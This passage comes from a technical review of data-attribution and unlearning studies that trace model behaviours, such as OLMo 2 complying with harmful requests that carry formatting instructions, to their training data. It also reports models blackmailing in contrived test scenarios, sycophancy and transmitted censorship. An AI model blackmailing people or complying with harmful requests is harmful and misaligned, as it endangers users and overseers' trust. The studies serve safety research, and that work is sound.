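Pretraining OLMo 3 again without each kind of text would take far too much compute. Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning instead, which alters a trained model so that it does worse on chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. Training normally moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. Here the gradient is replaced by

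g_keep / ‖g_keep‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖,

where g_keep comes from text the model should keep and g_forget from text it should forget. The first term lowers the loss on the text to keep, and the second raises it on the text to forget. Dividing by the lengths gives the two equal weight. The process normally stops when the altered model finds the forgotten text as hard to predict as the original model finds a shuffled version of it.

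For each test and each of the 24 topics, they made the model forget the 200 documents in that topic with the most influence on the test. As a control, they made it forget random documents from the same topic. Three runs of each gave 72 pairs per test. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost by forgetting influential documents than by forgetting random ones:

| Test | Accuracy before forgetting | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
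|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Total losses were also small. In a separate experiment, the model was made to forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Forgetting Education & Jobs lowered scores the most on average, by 2.7 points on SocialIQA, 2.6 on MMLU Social Sciences and 1.0 on each of the other two benchmarks.

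The size of the control is unclear. The first version of the paper reports random sets of the same size as the influential ones, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's data page, lists 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones. A larger control would strengthen the SocialIQA result if forgetting more documents does more damage, but it may not, because the stopping rule depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on the number of documents.

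Matlin and colleagues call the causal support partial because only SocialIQA gave a clear result. They add that unlearning can show that a set of documents matters, but not which ones or how. Unlearning also starts from the trained model, so its effect may differ from that of retraining without the text.

The comparison doesn't test the map of bins directly either, because both sets of documents come from the same topic. The SocialIQA result shows that the scores can identify important documents within a topic, but not that Literature matters more to SocialIQA than other topics do. Evidence about whole topics is weaker, because forgetting random text from the whole corpus often did as much damage as forgetting text from a single topic.

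Making the model forget text about social life did have a large effect on ToMBench, a test of understanding other people's thoughts and intentions. Accuracy on three kinds of social question fell by 12 or 24 points more than in a control run, depending on the measure. Yet the topic's attribution score was unremarkable, and across topics the scores did not predict how much accuracy fell.

Accuracy on SocialIQA may also be unusually easy to damage. When the model forgot text selected for its influence on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points on SocialIQA and only 0.3 on ARC-Challenge. Matlin and colleagues divided the damage to SocialIQA by the average damage to the other three tests. This ratio was 8.6 after the model forgot influential documents about literature and 11.6 after it forgot random ones about literature, so choosing literature documents by influence did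 not make the damage more specific to SocialIQA.

A stricter control would be to make the model forget documents from the same topic that strongly influence one of the other tests, then measure the loss on SocialIQA. If the loss were just as large, the documents found using the scores would matter to the model in general, not to social reasoning in particular.

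## Harmful requests with and without formatting instructions in OLMo 2

SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge differ in style as well as subject, whereas Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studies two classes of prompt that differ by a single phrase. The model was OLMo 2 7B, one generation older than the model Matlin and colleagues used. It had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit or a required tone, but still refused the same requests without one.

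The change happened during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled accepted and the other rejected. OLMo 2's preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one.

Ai2 published versions of the model from before and after DPO, so Xiao and Aranguri could compare them. They took 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 100 responses per prompt, with and without the formatting instruction, and used the language model GPT-5-mini to judge which were harmful. The share of harmful responses rose sharply after DPO, but only when the instruction was present. For one request, it rose from 0% to 95% with the instruction and stayed at 0% without it. The effect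 was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

Each harmful request is paired with the same request plus a formatting instruction, so the topic can't explain the difference in behaviour. But the instruction also makes the prompt longer. Adding to the plain request a phrase of the same length that contains no instruction would show whether the formatting instruction itself matters.

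The way Ai2 built the preference data may have caused this unintentionally. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. If the rubric gave credit for following instructions, a harmful answer that kept to a word limit could outscore a refusal.

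### Ranking preference pairs with a probe

Xiao and Aranguri looked for the responsible pairs by comparing activations. Let a(x, y) be the average activation vector for response y to prompt x, always computed with the pre-DPO model. The method has three steps:

1. Take 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the pre-DPO model refuses and the DPO model answers. For each, subtract a(x, refusal) from a(x, harmful answer). The average of these differences is the probe, b.
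2. For each preference pair i, compute dᵢ = a(xᵢ, accepted) − a(xᵢ, rejected).
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine between b and dᵢ.

A pair ranks high if its accepted response differs from its rejected one in the same way that the model's answers after DPO differ from its answers before. The top-ranked pairs contained harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. Most of the bottom-ranked pairs contained similar requests, but the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied.

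In Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, attribution methods confused refusals with unsafe conversations because the two share a topic and style. Here both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. A pair that trains the model to refuse then gets a negative score.

To find the 150, Xiao and Aranguri had another language model write 8,000 requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept a request only if the DPO model gave harmful answers with the instruction and the other three combinations of model and prompt produced none. Fewer than 2% passed, so the probe represents the clearest cases of the behaviour.

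### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

The full preference dataset has 378,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri changed it in three ways, repeated DPO from the same starting model each time, and measured harmful responses to the 120 requests with formatting instructions:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
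| Swap the accepted and rejected labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving any of four source models | 84% |

The first result is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs contributed to the behaviour, since they make up only 8% of the data. Removing them had no noticeable effect on tests of mathematics and instruction following, although the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

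As with Yao and Liu's label changes, swapping is a bigger intervention than removal. At the start of DPO, it changes a pair's effect on the model twice as much, because it reverses the effect instead of cancelling it. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the data contains systematically mislabelled pairs, and reading the top-ranked ones supports this. The 78% figure adds less support than it seems to, because swapping 30,000 pairs to favour refusal would probably reduce harmful answers even if those pairs had never caused any. Removal is therefore the better test of what caused the behaviour, even if swapping is better at fixing it. Swapping also slightly lowered the mathematics score.

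The 84% figure should be read with caution because it is the best of four attempts. The researchers calculated what share of each of the 20 source models' accepted responses appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped the four models with the highest shares. They did this with four different rankings, and each led to a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity.

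Dropping four models also removes far more data. If all 20 models were equally common, about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000, would involve at least one of the four. Dropping four models at random would show how much of the reduction came from losing that much data.

### Comparing the probe with a judge and with LESS

Xiao and Aranguri tested two other rankings. For the first, an LLM judge (GPT-5-mini) rated the toxicity of every response, and they ranked each pair by the accepted response's rating minus the rejected one's. The second used LESS, a gradient method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) designed to choose fine-tuning data that would improve a particular skill.

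LESS resembles TracIn in adding up gradient similarities over several checkpoints:

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇L(query, θₜ), Γ(z, θₜ)),

where θₜ are the parameters at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the average learning rate during that pass through the data. Γ(z, θₜ) is the step that training on z would produce. TracIn uses the gradient itself for this, but most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. The step can therefore point in a different direction from the gradient.

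Xia and colleagues used cosine similarity because short responses tend to have gradients with larger norms, so using the dot product selected too many short responses. To save computation, LESS computes gradients only for a small set of added parameters, which it first trains on 5% of the data. It then reduces the gradients' dimension by random projection. In the original experiments, training on the 5% of examples that LESS ranked highest often worked better than training on all 270,000.

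For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri replaced the ordinary loss with the DPO loss. Their queries were the probe's 150 requests, each with a harmful answer marked as accepted and a harmless one as rejected. LESS therefore also used a contrast between two answers.

Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour under all three rankings. The probe's ranking gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the judge and LESS both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. The probe may be good at finding many relevant pairs without ranking the most important ones first.

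The researchers also removed pairs at random, but this control is easy to beat because a random 30,000 would contain only about 8% of the pairs that reward harmful answers. The judge is a stricter comparison because it also targets pairs whose accepted response is the more toxic one. The probe did better than the judge at 30,000 pairs, which suggests that the probe's ranking captures something besides toxicity. Rosser and Lee had much less success with either approach on broader behaviours of OLMo 3.

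Ranking training examples by harmfulness can fail to find the ones that cause misalignment, even when the ranking identifies harmful text accurately. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a general set of questions were misaligned. They trained 12 models for each filtering experiment. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that the safety classifier WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference.

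Paulo and colleagues then mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC less well, but removing data by EK-FAC's scores changed the model at least as much as removing it by WildGuard's. Some bad advice evidently affects the model more than other bad advice, and a harmfulness rating captures only part of the difference.

The probe is also cheaper to run. Ranking the full dataset took 12 hours on one H100 processor, or about $30, compared with 128 hours ($320) for LESS and $500 in fees for the judge. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 requests used to build the probe. Testing 8,000 requests with 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt means generating 3.2 million responses and scoring them with GPT-5-mini. The judge scored 756,000 responses for $500, so at the same price per response, the scoring alone would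 cost about $2,100. LESS also used the 150 requests, but the judge did not need them. The probe is therefore cheap mainly for someone who already has examples of the behaviour.

### Why does the formatting instruction matter?

The probe compares the model's activations before and after DPO on requests that have a formatting instruction. Requests without one helped to select the 150 prompts, but the probe doesn't use their activations. The removal test therefore shows which pairs taught the model to answer harmful requests that have a formatting instruction, but it doesn't show why the training didn't have the same effect on requests without one.

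Subtracting a second probe computed from the bare requests would help only a little. It would cancel changes that DPO made to all responses, such as greater length. But both models refuse the bare requests, so the result would still mostly be the difference between answering and refusing.

One possible explanation is that formatting instructions are more common in pairs that reward harmful answers than in pairs that reward refusals. The top-ranked pairs fit this idea, but one of the five bottom-ranked pairs also came with detailed instructions about wording. Counting formatting instructions in both groups would be a simple way to check this.

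Pairs with harmless requests could also be responsible. If the accepted response follows a formatting instruction and the rejected one ignores it, the pair may teach the model to prioritise formatting instructions whatever the request. The probe would probably miss these pairs because neither response is a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri tried a judge that considered both instruction following and toxicity, but it made no significant difference. However, they told it to give harmless requests a neutral score, so it couldn't have found these pairs either. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) makes this kind of explanation more plausible because it reports that models misgeneralise a wide variety of features.

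Retraining could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would delete equal numbers of pairs from three groups: pairs that reward harmful answers to requests with formatting instructions, pairs that reward harmful answers to requests without them, and harmless pairs about formatting. They would then measure how often the model answers each type of request harmfully. They should also delete pairs that reward refusal. If those pairs keep the model refusing requests without formatting instructions, deleting them would close the gap by making the model answer both types.

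DPO may also have had a wider effect than the main comparison suggests. When Xiao and Aranguri clustered random conversations and preference pairs by the similarity of their activation differences, they found a group of harmful requests, some with formatting instructions and some without, that only the DPO model answered. They don't claim that this search would have singled out the role of formatting.

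### The steering test

The best evidence that the probe is related to formatting comes from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. When Xiao and Aranguri added the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations, harmful answers became much more common for requests with a formatting instruction but hardly increased for requests without one. If the probe represented general compliance, one might expect harmful answers to increase for both.

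But steering that makes the model more compliant in general could produce the same result if the model was already less likely to answer requests without the formatting instruction. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −4 with the instruction and −10 without it. The model then answers 2% of requests with the instruction and almost none without it, so it seems to refuse both kinds. If steering adds 6 to both log-odds, the rates become 88% and 2%.

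In that case, the model already treated the two kinds of prompt differently before DPO, but the difference wasn't visible because both rates were close to zero. The 378,000 preference pairs would explain why the model became more compliant, but the effect of the instruction would come from earlier training. As with the dogs and fish, the choice of measured behaviour matters, because comparing the log-odds of a harmful answer with and without the instruction in the pre-DPO model would reveal a difference that isn't visible in the rates.

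Varying the steering strength would also help, since Xiao and Aranguri report results for only one strength. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) steered models towards refusal at many strengths and found S-shaped curves, as a threshold would produce. If stronger steering made the pre-DPO model also answer requests without formatting instructions, the probe would look more like a general compliance direction.

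### Predicting changes for one type of prompt

Bhalla and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, compared types of prompt directly. They studied Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that often match recognisable concepts. For a type of prompt A and a group of response features R, they computed

Δ = average of (R in accepted − R in rejected) on prompts of type A − the same average on all other prompts.

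A large positive Δ predicts that DPO will increase R more on prompts of type A than elsewhere. They then tested such predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on the data. Predictions about response features across the whole dataset closely matched the actual changes (R² = 0.9), but predictions for particular types of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). They attribute this partly to the fact that a type of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

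Preventing such changes was harder than predicting them. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including flattery in response to physics questions. The best intervention for each behaviour produced a statistically significant reduction in only one, inventing links on sensitive topics. They suspect that the other three overlap with broader behaviours that the rest of the data also teaches.

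DPO on Dolci also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, many of the preference pairs that caused this used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer. A formatting instruction may therefore be one of several ways of presenting a harmful request that preference data happens to reward. Sun, Conmy and Engels likewise found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that OLMo 3's safety-related values weakened during DPO. They predicted changes in its values from activation differences within preference pairs, without any training, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

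### Concept Influence

The probe's scores involve no gradients, so it isn't obvious that they estimate influence at all. Kowal and colleagues provide a partial justification. Their method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence function but changes the measured behaviour from the loss on a query text to v·a(x), the model's activation on text x along a direction v that stands for a concept. Up to sign and scale,

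score(z) = ∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Incidental words in the query affect v·a(x) only if they change how strongly the model represents the concept.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in three steps:

1. Replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does.
2. Ignore how the model's parameters connect its activations on x with its activations on the training text. This leaves v multiplied by the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
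3. Approximate that gradient by a difference in activations, which gives v·[a(training response) − a(the model's own response)].

They call the result projection difference. Dropping the model's own response gives a simpler score, the vector filter. Xiao and Aranguri's score looks like projection difference with the rejected response in place of the model's own and both vectors scaled to the same length. It can therefore be seen as a rough influence estimate, although the derivation was for ordinary fine-tuning, not DPO.

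The second simplification removes the test text x from the formula, which matters when comparing classes. For a fixed direction v, a training pair then gets the same score whether or not the test prompts have formatting instructions, so its contrast score is always zero. The full method keeps x, so with v as a direction for compliance, researchers could measure v·a(x) on requests with the instruction, subtract its value on the same requests without it, and estimate which training pairs increase that difference. This would address the question that the OLMo 2 probe leaves open, but it would require computing gradients for every pair.

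Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model on half ordinary examples and half bad ones, which contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They then removed the top-scored examples, retrained, and had a language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were. Concept Influence generally worked better than ordinary influence functions.

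The simple scores were competitive when the training examples resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on those two datasets. But when the bad examples were mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The OLMo 2 study was a favourable case for a probe because many of the responsible pairs, like the test prompts, were harmful requests with formatting instructions.

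In one example of the problem with incidental words, a fine-tuned model wrote an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", traced it to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions each took about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57 seconds.

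Kowal and colleagues also used OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The simplest method did best here, but all the "evil" scores were low, so no method had much harmful behaviour to remove.

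## Assistant habits in OLMo 3 that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee looked for the training examples behind seven habits of OLMo 3, such as putting words in bold and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For six of the seven, deleting the examples that attribution methods ranked highest generally worked no better than deleting examples at random. They had expected results similar to those for OLMo 2, where removing 8% of the preference pairs cut harmful answers by 63%.

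They compared two versions of one model on the same questions. The earlier version had finished pretraining and mid-training, a later stage with more mathematics, code and reasoning. The later version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Topic and wording can't explain a difference between the versions, because the questions are identical. But the versions also differ in how well they act as an assistant, which turned out to be an important confounder.

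### Seven habits and four rankings

To save computation, Rosser and Lee used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole 7-billion-parameter model. They wrote 100 questions for each habit and had another language model score the answers. The other five habits were presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, giving answers favourable to the Chinese government, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user.

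They ranked the training documents for each habit in four ways:

- EK-FAC estimated each document's influence on answers that showed the habit.
- The activation method measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on questions that bring out the habit. It then compared that change with the change on each training document, using the cosine.
- The probe came from answers that a larger OLMo model had written to show either the habit or its opposite. A logistic regression found the direction ŵ that separated their activations. A document's score was ŵ·(h − μ), where h is its average activation vector and μ is the mean over all training documents.
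- An LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash) read each document and gave it a score from −5 to 5.

The researchers deleted the top 10% under each ranking, and later the top 25%, then retrained from the mid-trained model. Only refusal clearly changed, and the probe and the judge worked best for it.

The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents contain "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", and only about 300 contain "feeling" at all. Deleting 2,500 documents could have removed all of these, yet the model told people their feelings were valid as often as before.

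In one run, the model did cite ethical frameworks less after Rosser and Lee removed the documents that the probe ranked highest for such frameworks. But it also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit, so this training run had largely failed to produce an assistant. Someone who measured only the targeted habit would have counted the run as a success.

The judge's instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which may have made it less likely to succeed. Those signs could plausibly help it find documents that encourage two-sided answers, but they are a poor guide to those that encourage bold text or sympathy.

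### Why the control succeeded

All four methods had passed a test in which the responsible documents were known. This was the half-and-half mixture of reckless financial advice and ordinary conversations, from which Rosser and Lee deleted 6,000 of the 12,000 documents:

| Ranking used for deletion | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
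| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC may not have passed, because its lead over random deletion could be due to chance. Each rate comes from 800 answers, which gives a standard error of a little over one percentage point. The activation method removed fewer pieces of bad advice than EK-FAC but lowered the rate about twice as much. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad advice affects a model more than other bad advice.

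In the control, removing a certain set of documents was certain to work, because a model trained only on the ordinary conversations gave no misaligned answers. Nobody knows whether such a set exists for bold formatting. The control shows that a judge can recognise reckless financial advice. But even if a judge recognises sympathetic documents equally well, removing them won't make the model less sympathetic if they aren't the cause.

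The deletions also differed in scale. The judge left only 163 pieces of bad advice in the mixture, whereas removing 10% of the fine-tuning data leaves 22,500 documents, any of which might support the habit in a less obvious way. In *GhostBusters*, a follow-up from November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda observe that LLM judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

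### Taught by fine-tuning, or already there?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for why the habits survived filtering. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through faint signals in nearly all the documents, so deleting any 10% removes about 10% of the signal. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have been able to play an assistant with these habits, and fine-tuning only makes it play that role more consistently. In that case, almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring the habits out.

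To test how much the choice of documents matters, the researchers trained the model on coding problems only, and separately on reasoning and science problems only. Most of the habits still appeared, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. A small group of documents is therefore probably not responsible for most of the habits. But the test doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because coding answers could carry faint signals or simply elicit the assistant.

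The test on bold formatting is more informative. Rosser and Lee stripped the double asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, so the result did not depend on any attribution score. The share of answers with bold text did not fall, so the model can't have learned to use bold from examples of it during fine-tuning. The documents may still have encouraged bold indirectly, for example through lists and headings, but the simpler explanation is that the model already had the habit before fine-tuning. The result is surprising enough that it needs replicating.

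Other tests looked for the habits in the mid-trained model, which often strayed from the question. Only 14.5% of its answers were usable as an assistant's reply, compared with 49% after the small fine-tuning run, so its low scores might reflect rambling more than the absence of a habit. Rosser and Lee tried two corrections. They started the model's reasoning with "Okay," which it often used on its own, and they separately counted only the usable answers. These corrections brought its scores closer to the fine-tuned model's and removed the difference for some habits, but not for bold formatting, validating feelings or refusal. However, only 4% to 30% of answers were usable, depending on the habit, so with about 100 answers per habit, some of these comparisons use only a few answers.

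They also took answers from the published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had both versions continue. By this test, the mid-trained model already had most of the habits:

| Habit | Did filtering beat random deletion? | Did coding-only training produce it? | Did the mid-trained model already have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Validating feelings | No | Weakly | No |
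| Bold formatting | No | Weakly | Yes |
| The other four | No | Yes | Yes |

Elicitation fits the last two rows well. Refusal looks like a habit that fine-tuning taught through identifiable documents, and another experiment supports this. When Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding-only data with the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned and rose above the level of the model trained without the top 10%. Adding the same number of random documents would show how much of this was due to the ranking.

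Validating feelings is the difficult habit to explain, because fine-tuning seems to have taught it but filtering didn't remove it. Perhaps a few dozen examples are enough to teach the habit and each ranking missed some, or perhaps the model generalises from a warm tone in documents that never mention feelings.

If most of the habits came from mid-training, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. OLMo 3's mid-training data includes Tulu 3, an earlier instruction collection that Ai2 also used in the fine-tuning data. So Rosser and Lee repeated some experiments on a version that had completed only pretraining and gave usable answers 0.6% of the time, fine-tuning it for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject reproduced less of the assistant's behaviour. Both results favour elicitation.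 However, the retrained models with weaker habits were often worse assistants too, so part of the improvement may be the same kind of failure as in the ethical-frameworks run.

The small training run limits all of these conclusions. The model it produced gave usable answers half as often as the published model, which gave them 98% of the time. A short run that changes few parameters is also less likely to teach a model anything new, which biases the results towards elicitation. Fine-tuning on the full dataset, which is a hundred times as large, could teach habits that 25,000 examples can't, and filtering would then have more to remove.

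### Replacing answers instead of dropping prompts

Filtering has also worked less well than hoped on larger models. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning data is an obvious place to intervene. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion after being told repeatedly that an answer is wrong.

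The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data, changing only the teacher, the model that writes the answers, between runs. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not with the answers already in the OLMo data, which other models had written. Those two traits therefore depend largely on the answers. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts, since it fell when the researchers switched to OLMo's prompts and the choice of teacher made little difference.

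They then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where either answer involved role-play. The results had the same pattern for both traits:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo data's answers | Present |
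| OLMo data's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Almost unchanged |

A model trained without prompts about dates has to generalise from Gemini's other answers, which apparently lead to the same confusion. Replacing the answers gives the model examples of a different response. This is a bigger intervention than dropping the prompts, so the second row alone couldn't show that Gemini's answers to those prompts had caused the trait. The first row is better evidence, because those answers produced the trait when everything else came from other teachers. The first and third rows together show that the selected answers are sufficient for the trait but not necessary.

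Many different sets of training examples each seem sufficient to produce blackmail. Using Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, also increased it. Google DeepMind argue that removing examples to trace a behaviour to its training data suits behaviours that need a few particular examples, but not those that any large enough subset can produce.

These results also weaken one version of the idea that traits are spread over all the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher's preference for owls by training only on number sequences the teacher wrote. Google DeepMind define subliminal learning as happening between models that share initial parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash don't share them, and neither do OLMo 3 and the models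 that wrote its fine-tuning answers. If faint signals carry traits in these experiments, they are probably ordinary ones, such as mild versions of a trait that a filter overlooks.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the comparison with openly available models. The teacher, Gemma 4, blackmailed in nearly every run of the test scenario. Training the student, a Nemotron model, on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 25.8%. Training without the 844 prompts that involved role-play gave a similar rate, 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmailed lowered the rate to 8.7%.

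Censorship of topics sensitive to the Chinese government was even harder to trace. A small Llama model denied about 1% of the documented facts in a test before training on answers from Qwen, and about 35% afterwards. Conmy had already removed every answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive, only four of the 20,000, so the influence must have come from answers on other subjects. Adding 660 prompts about China lowered the rate to about 5% when the answers were honest and raised it to 48% when they were Qwen's.

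Conmy also tested a specific version of the elicitation hypothesis on a student that had learned negative emotion from another Gemma model. In this version, the student comes to identify as Gemma and then behaves as it predicts Gemma would. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but did not reduce the negative emotion it expressed. A broader version of the hypothesis may still be correct, since a model can adopt a character without identifying it by name.

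### Rewriting the influential examples

The Google DeepMind team chose which answers to replace by guessing what might matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores instead. They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as those based on a false premise. For each of four small language models, they used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data by its influence on 300 such refusals. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest scores, which should encourage declining, and the 2.5% with the lowest, which should discourage it.

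They then retrained with those examples deleted, counted twice, or rewritten so that the same prompt received a different answer. Deleting and double-counting had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers so that they declined had a clear effect. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-scored rewritten | Bottom-scored rewritten |
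|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also declined more questions they could have answered. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of refusals that were correct fell from 77% to 68% when the bottom-scored examples were rewritten.

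The random control shows that the scores identified good examples to change, but not that the original answers had the effects the scores predicted. Deleting examples and counting them twice tested those predictions directly, and the predictions mostly failed. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, so an example's extreme rank mattered more than whether it had seemed to encourage or discourage declining. Luo and colleagues found that examples at both ends tended to involve unanswerable questions, so the scores may have worked mainly by picking out relevant prompts.

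Selecting examples with a probe for unanswerability and rewriting their responses to decline had a much smaller effect, so relevance to the topic wasn't the whole explanation. Many of those responses probably declined already, which left little to change.

The advantage of influence scores also varied when they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. Rewriting top-scored examples to comply cut the safety score on one benchmark from 0.84 to 0.42, while rewriting random examples cut it only to 0.63. Choosing examples by influence made almost no difference on another benchmark, where the score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 with top-scored examples and to 0.35 with random ones. Rewriting top-scored examples to refuse improved safety but halved the score on a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

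Luo and colleagues barely affected refusal by deleting top-scored examples, although refusal was the one habit that Rosser and Lee could filter out. Rosser and Lee deleted at least four times as large a share of the data and had most success with the probe and the judge, whereas Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC. Whether a behaviour can be filtered out may therefore depend on the method and how much data is deleted, as well as on the behaviour.

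### What a failed removal test rules out

Researchers can test whether a behaviour depended on the top-scored examples by deleting them and retraining. If the behaviour changes no more than it does after random deletion, either it did not depend on the deleted examples or the effect is too small for the test to detect. Researchers cannot defend the claim that it depended on those examples by saying that removal was the wrong intervention.

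The examples may still be able to teach the behaviour, even though filtering them out didn't remove it. When several parts of the data are each sufficient to teach it, removing any one of them has almost no effect, and an accurate score for each should be near zero. Testing whether the examples can teach the behaviour requires adding them to data that doesn't produce it, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal, and comparing the result with adding a matched random set. Rewriting instead tests where new examples would change the model most.

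Researchers can test whether documents cause a habit by adding them to training data that doesn't produce it, but even training on coding problems produces most of OLMo 3's habits. The version that skipped mid-training may be a better starting point, because narrow training gave it less of the assistant's behaviour. Researchers could fine-tune that version on coding problems plus the documents ranked highest for validating feelings, then check whether the habit increases more than it does when they add the same number of random conversations instead.

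## Training examples whose effect depends on the rest of the data

Some training examples teach a model almost nothing on their own but have a large effect once certain other examples are present. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Truthful AI reported cases in which those other examples were harmless and correctly labelled. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose remedies supposedly get stronger when diluted.

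The two classes here are inputs that contain a marker and inputs that don't. The question is why the model treats them differently.

### Mislabelled digits with a white patch

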